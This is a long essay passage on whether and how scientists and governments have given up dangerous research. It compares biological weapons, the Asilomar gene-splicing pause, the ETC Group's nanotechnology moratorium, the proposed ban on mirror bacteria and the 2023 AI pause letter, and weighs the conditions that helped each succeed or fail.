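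Suppose a dangerous replicator becomes possible in 20 years and a reliable defence in 25, and each year in between carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. Delaying both inventions by ten years leaves the risk unchanged, because the gap is still five years. Getting the defence three years sooner reduces the risk to about 2 per cent, and delaying only the replicator by five years eliminates it.

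Developing defences first works only if people can tell protective research from dangerous research. Infrared satellites and dust monitors are easy to classify because they cannot copy themselves, and building them does not show anyone how to make a replicator. Defensive robots are much harder to classify. Freitas expects them to require molecular technology about as sophisticated as the replicators they fight, and a factory that could make 10²¹ of them could also make weapons. Drexler's laboratory arms race would require researchers to design attacks as well as defences. Even research unrelated to weapons can have dangerous results, as when an Australian team trying to control mice made a deadlier mousepox virus.

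Freitas and Merkle propose avoiding this problem by classifying the developers instead of the research, encouraging responsible groups to build defences quickly while hindering "nations of concern". Bostrom also thought that work that helped attackers and defenders equally could be beneficial if responsible countries did it. But countries would not agree on which of them were responsible. A government listed as a nation of concern would have good reason to start a secret programme, which could make the arms race worse.

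Joy had included intelligent robots among the technologies to limit. The law professor John McGinnis disagreed in his 2010 article *Accelerating AI*. He argued that nobody could verify a ban on dangerous artificial intelligence, because people could do the research in a garage and countries would gain military power by cheating. He wanted to change the order of invention instead, by having the government fund research on AI that would be friendly to people so that it would arrive before the dangerous kind.

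His argument about verification has weakened, because training the most capable AI systems now takes enormous data centres, which inspectors could find far more easily than a garage. His alternative also depends on separating safe research from dangerous research, but funding the first can speed up the second. For example, methods for making language models follow instructions made them safer in some ways but also much more useful, which attracted money to build more powerful ones.

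### Accidents, lone attackers and hostile states

| | Accident | Lone attacker or small group | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active shield | Useful if something escapes | Strongest option, if already in place | Uncertain, since a state could design around it |
| Design rules | Strongest option | Weak, but they make stolen machines harder to convert | Almost no protection |
| Order of invention | Monitoring could be ready before the first replicators | Decides whether a defence exists in time | Works only if the rival does not get ahead |

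Design rules are the best protection against accidents because they work before anything has escaped, and manufacturers have their own reasons to follow them. They also avoid the dangers of a shield. However, they have not been tested on molecular replicators because nobody has built one.

A lone attacker would be harder to stop. Bradbury thought such a person would probably lack the resources to build a replicator. If so, the attacker would have to steal or modify a machine someone else had designed, and physical safeguards could slow that down. But if nanofactories became common and a complete design for a free-range replicator leaked, only a shield could stop everyone who might use it.

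A hostile state could obtain a copy of the shield and test replicators against it until one got through. A shield that worked would let its owner attack without fearing the enemy's replicators, and a rival might strike first to prevent that, as in the arms race Gubrud described. Sharing the shield would reduce the rival's fear but also let the rival look for weaknesses.

Governments might therefore need the kind of agreement Joy wanted, at least on weapons. Jacobstein suggests that sensors made with nanotechnology could make treaties easier to verify, if the inspectors have better technology than the countries they inspect. He points out that massive violations of the biological weapons treaty began almost immediately, but that international cooperation has partly limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The group that drafted the guidelines saw reasonable arguments on both sides and did not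 endorse a treaty.

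## When scientists have given up or paused a line of research

Joy's main precedent for relinquishment was the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons. It led to an international treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a huge scale. Biologists later paused gene-splicing experiments for several months, and many now oppose building a type of bacterium that could spread out of control. A campaign to halt nanotechnology, however, persuaded no government.

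### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s the US Army had stockpiled seven biological warfare agents, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, and filled bomblets and spray tanks with them, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. President Richard Nixon ended the programme on 25 November 1969, after 25 years of work. He promised that the United States would never use biological weapons, ordered the army to destroy its stocks and allowed only defensive research to continue. Three months later he gave up toxin weapons as well.

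Nixon's advisers did not greatly value the germ weapons he was giving up. A six-month government review had concluded that they offered no compelling military advantage, and the country already had nuclear weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that germ weapons were cheap, so developing them further would mostly help poorer countries to threaten the United States.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the promise to other countries. It bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

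The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders in the early 1970s that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. The government then built a network of laboratories and factories with tens of thousands of employees, and disguised much of it as civilian research. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

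This history counts against Joy's hope that scientists would report violations. If only 1,000 of the employees had understood the programme's purpose, and each had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in any given year, about ten a year would have done so. In fact, the first senior scientist to reveal the programme to the West, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, about 15 years after it began.

Ken Alibek, one of the programme's former leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in 1991 and finding no weapons programme. Earlier inspections might have removed that excuse, although Soviet leaders might have refused to admit inspectors or found another reason to continue.

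From 1994 to 2001, negotiators tried and failed to add inspections to the treaty. Dando and Whitby (2024) report that the treaty's members set up a working group in 2022 that could consider verification and legally binding measures. But Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) call discussions of these subjects "long-stalled" in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*.

Part of the difficulty is that the treaty defines a biological weapon by its purpose. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organization, argues that this is a strength, since a definition based on intent can cover new technologies that no list of germs would have included. But an inspector cannot see intent, because the same steel tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb. A laboratory that made a dangerous organism out of curiosity could also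 argue that it had not broken the treaty.

Research on defence has its own risks. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory had sent them. Anyone who bans a replicator but pays for research on defences against it, as Freitas recommended, has to decide how much dangerous material the researchers may handle.

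The convention still achieved something, as the United States destroyed its arsenal and no government now openly claims a right to such weapons. A treaty that most countries obey is well worth having when the weapons kill people in one city or region. Replicators that can survive and spread in the wild are a harder case, because a single leak from one secret programme might cause a global disaster.

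### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which copied the new genes along with their own. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. Berg's group feared that altered bacteria might spread among people, because the laboratory bacterium *Escherichia coli* is related to strains that live in the human gut.

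Nobody inspected laboratories to check that they had stopped, but there is no well-documented case of anyone breaking the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their scientists mostly knew one another.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to restart most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria. One weakened strain could grow only if supplied with a chemical that is scarce in the human gut, which served much the same purpose as the artificial "vitamin" in the Foresight guidelines. The scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

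The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. It could withdraw money from universities that ignored them, but not from private companies, which it did not fund. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing rivals to copy the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, as biologists became convinced that ordinary gene splicing was much safer than they had feared. From 1982, diabetics could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

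Dyson was right to admire this episode, but the scientists never tried to give up gene splicing. A researcher who expects to resume work within a year has much less reason to cheat than one whose field has closed for good. The experiments also turned out to be mostly harmless, so the Asilomar rules never had to contain an organism that could have caused a catastrophe.

The organizers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting dealt only with accidents. While American biologists were discussing how to splice genes safely, the Soviet weapons programme was starting to use the same techniques to make germs more dangerous.

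### The campaign against nanotechnology

The ETC Group, a small environmental organization based in Canada, wanted governments to stop nanotechnology before it spread. In July 2002 it called for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials and a worldwide review of their effects. According to Foresight Institute's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials*, the group cited claims that nanoparticles were appearing in the livers of laboratory animals.

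In a January 2003 report quoted in Reason's *The Smaller the Better*, ETC Group added a much broader demand, that molecular manufacturing "must not proceed—even in the laboratory" without broad public understanding and assessment. That April, ETC Group (2003) warned that molecular manufacturing looked closer than many people had believed. The group was now worried both about whether tiny particles are poisonous, a present concern, and about machines that build things molecule by molecule, a distant one.

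The campaign came at a time of public alarm. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had appeared in November 2002, and Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* treated it, Joy's essay and the ETC report as parts of one attack on the field. Prince Charles raised concerns about nanotechnology in 2003, and Physics World describes "banner headlines" about robots turning the planet into grey goo. The prince wrote the following year that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe such robots would devour the Earth. He was worried about new materials, and compared the possible harm to that caused by thalidomide, a drug that led to severe birth defects.

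People in the field responded very differently to the two parts of ETC's case. Kevin Ausman, who helped run a nanotechnology research centre at Rice University and was quoted in Taipei Times (2003), credited ETC with being the first non-scientific group to address the toxicity of nanomaterials. But he regretted that it also warned of dangers he considered science fiction. Christine Peterson, a cofounder of the Foresight Institute, called the group's leader, Pat Mooney, "a sincere, smart man" and advised colleagues not to make fun of him. Treder's organization, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, shared some of ETC's fears about molecular manufacturing, but its *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) opposed stopping all research.

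The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the subject. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at their workshop in late 2003 thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The final report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), judged such machines too far off to concern regulators. It called for urgent research on nanoparticles and rules to limit people's exposure to them. It concluded that a general moratorium was not justified, but recommended that loose manufactured nanoparticles not be used in environmental clean-up until researchers knew more.

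No government adopted ETC Group's moratorium. The group's *Size Matters!* (2003) reasonably objected that companies were scaling up production of particles while neither Europe nor North America appeared to have rules to protect workers. But the group asked thousands of laboratories and manufacturers to stop making products that had little in common except their size. The Royal Society's narrower proposal covered one use of one kind of material, which a regulator could act on.

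The campaign also had no noticeable effect on self-replicating machines, because hardly anyone was trying to build them and governments had already chosen to fund other kinds of nanotechnology. The absence of assemblers today is therefore not evidence that relinquishment works.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

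In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists from nine countries, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* summarizes the argument of a 299-page technical report. Some of the group had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves one day, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

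A mirror bacterium could be a free-range replicator. *E. coli* can grow on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so a mirror version could live on them too. Adamala and colleagues think many natural environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough of these nutrients for common bacteria to grow. Genetic engineers could also enable mirror bacteria to eat ordinary glucose.

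The natural enemies of bacteria might not stop mirror bacteria. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Immune systems rely heavily on the shapes of molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to recognize an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Healthy animals destroy the ordinary bacteria that regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, but mirror bacteria that got in might multiply.

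Bradbury found it reassuring that no natural replicator has taken over the world. This is less reassuring about mirror bacteria, because they would escape some of the controls that limit natural bacteria. They would still face other limits, such as running out of food, and would be worse than natural bacteria at using many nutrients.

The scientists claim less than some headlines suggested. They "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they do not predict that everyone would die. Nobody can test the full scenario without making a mirror organism, but researchers can safely test parts of it, for example by exposing immune cells to single mirror molecules.

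Building a mirror bacterium would be much harder than any biological engineering so far. Chemists can make large working mirror proteins and mirror DNA or RNA about a thousand units long. Biologists are trying to assemble ordinary living cells from non-living parts. If they succeed, somebody could use the same method with mirror parts. Adamala and colleagues thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away and would require large investments.

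#### What the scientists want to give up

The proposed ban is a good example of fine-grained relinquishment. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs, and the scientists want no new restrictions on making them for this use. They also want research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue. They would forbid research that aims to create a mirror organism. They would also forbid making a complete mirror genome or the full set of mirror proteins that a cell needs, which are both late steps toward such an organism. They suggest that governments consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks for mirror DNA and RNA. These are not available from natural sources, so anyone attempting a mirror cell would have to buy or make them.

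Scientists considered allowing mirror bacteria that depend on an artificial nutrient but rejected the idea. Evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and once a safe version existed, a biologist could remove the safeguard fairly easily. The Foresight guidelines have the same weakness against deliberate misuse, but nobody knows how hard removing such a safeguard from a molecular machine would be.

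Some specialists want to stop the work even earlier. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that malicious groups could not make mirror organisms unless legitimate laboratories first did most of the research. It therefore calls for a wide gap between permitted work and a living mirror cell, even if that sacrifices some useful applications. This argument is the opposite of More's fear that restraint leaves the field to the irresponsible. It is more convincing here because each remaining step would be difficult and expensive for a group working alone.

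#### The response so far

The warning persuaded many people quickly. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the analysis and supported its main findings. It also reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, including several who once pursued that goal. Further discussions followed in 2025, one of them at Asilomar. According to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026), the World Health Organization explained the danger in a Q&A in February 2026 and supported continued work on useful mirror molecules.

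In July 2026, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the most detailed plan for a government. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the United States to work with China and other scientific powers, share its assessments openly and avoid any statement that might start a race. They also want it to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so.

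A country gains no protection from owning a mirror bacterium, which would infect its own people and crops as readily as an enemy's. Adamala and colleagues say researchers could study detection methods and countermeasures without making one. So although More would have seen the promise as unilateral disarmament, the United States would give up very little by making it. The promise might make other governments less suspicious, though the Soviet case shows that it would not guarantee their honesty.

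RAND also rejects the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing harm as it appears. That approach worked for gene splicing, where biologists began with strict rules and relaxed them as they learned more. With mirror life, containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs before then, so they want work on laws and treaties to start now.

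Restraint is still mostly voluntary. Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell. They think people might continue this work because they reject the scientific warnings, trust their own safety measures or imagine they could control mirror bacteria as a weapon.

#### Scientists who are not convinced

In a news item from the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), a Dr Perrin complained that the report should have said more about how the immune system might respond and about the many existing drugs. The criticism is fair, since the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, for example, is identical to its mirror image and so might work against mirror bacteria. But nobody could treat every forest and wild animal with drugs, and the loss of wild plants or crops could kill people whom antibiotics had cured. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist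 and coauthor of the warning, replied that everyone needs to agree on how to proceed because an escape could be devastating worldwide.

A commentator in Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science* was suspicious, writing that scientists create a challenge, warn of its risks and then propose solutions under their own leadership. The scientists do gain attention this way, and some might gain research money, but several also gave up an ambition of their own. Their motives also do not affect whether an immune system can recognize a mirror protein.

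### Which conditions went with success

In March 2023, AI researchers and executives called for a pause in an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety rules that independent outside experts would oversee. No leading laboratory paused in response. The letter concerned software, not self-replicating machines, and it has more in common with Asilomar than with the weapons treaty because it would have slowed the work without ending it. Conditions were much less favourable than in those earlier cases. Only a few companies could afford to train the most capable models, which should have made an agreement easier, but those companies expected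 to earn billions from AI, and there was no agreed way to tell in advance whether a new system would be more powerful than GPT-4.

| | Timing | Who had to agree | Value of what they would give up | The line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | After armies had them | Governments | Low to American leaders, high to Soviet ones | The purpose of the work |
| Gene splicing | Soon after the first experiments | A small group of laboratories | High, but they expected to restart soon | Named experiments |
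| Nanotechnology | After products were on sale | Thousands of companies and laboratories | High | Almost anything new and very small |
| Mirror life | Probably at least ten years before anyone could do it | Mostly specialized laboratories, so far | Low | A mirror organism and the last steps towards it |
| AI in 2023 | After wide use | A few large companies | Very high | Systems more powerful than GPT-4, with no agreed measure |

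Seeing little value in a line of research seems to have helped most in getting people to give it up. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which drew a vague line between permitted and banned work and provided no inspectors. American leaders gave up germ weapons because they thought the weapons added little, while Soviet leaders wanted them and cheated. The comparison isn't perfect, because the American government would also have found it harder to hide such a large programme from Congress and the press.

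The Carnegie Endowment makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. When scientists tried to limit the bomb, countries already had it and gained a strategic advantage from owning it. By contrast, nobody has a mirror bacterium, and most experts see little benefit in having one.

A clear limit on research matters because people need to know what they have promised not to do. A chemist can tell whether she is making one mirror protein or a whole mirror genome, but a manufacturer in 2003 would have found it harder to tell whether a new sunscreen or computer chip was the kind of nanotechnology that worried ETC. Berg's group also benefited from being small, because scientists who all know one another can notice when one of them breaks a promise.

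Agreement is easier to reach early, when few people have built careers or companies on the technology. But the promise not to build a mirror bacterium is still untested, because none of the scientists who make that promise can build one yet. It will be harder to keep if synthetic cells become routine and one laboratory can complete the remaining steps in a few months.

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. All five are also well known, and researchers may have quietly dropped other dangerous ideas without anyone recording it. Giving up a technology of little value is a less impressive success, because few people would have built it anyway, but an agreement can still stop those few. Mirror bacteria had no market and no obvious military use, yet several capable scientists wanted to make them until they and their colleagues worked out what the bacteria might do.
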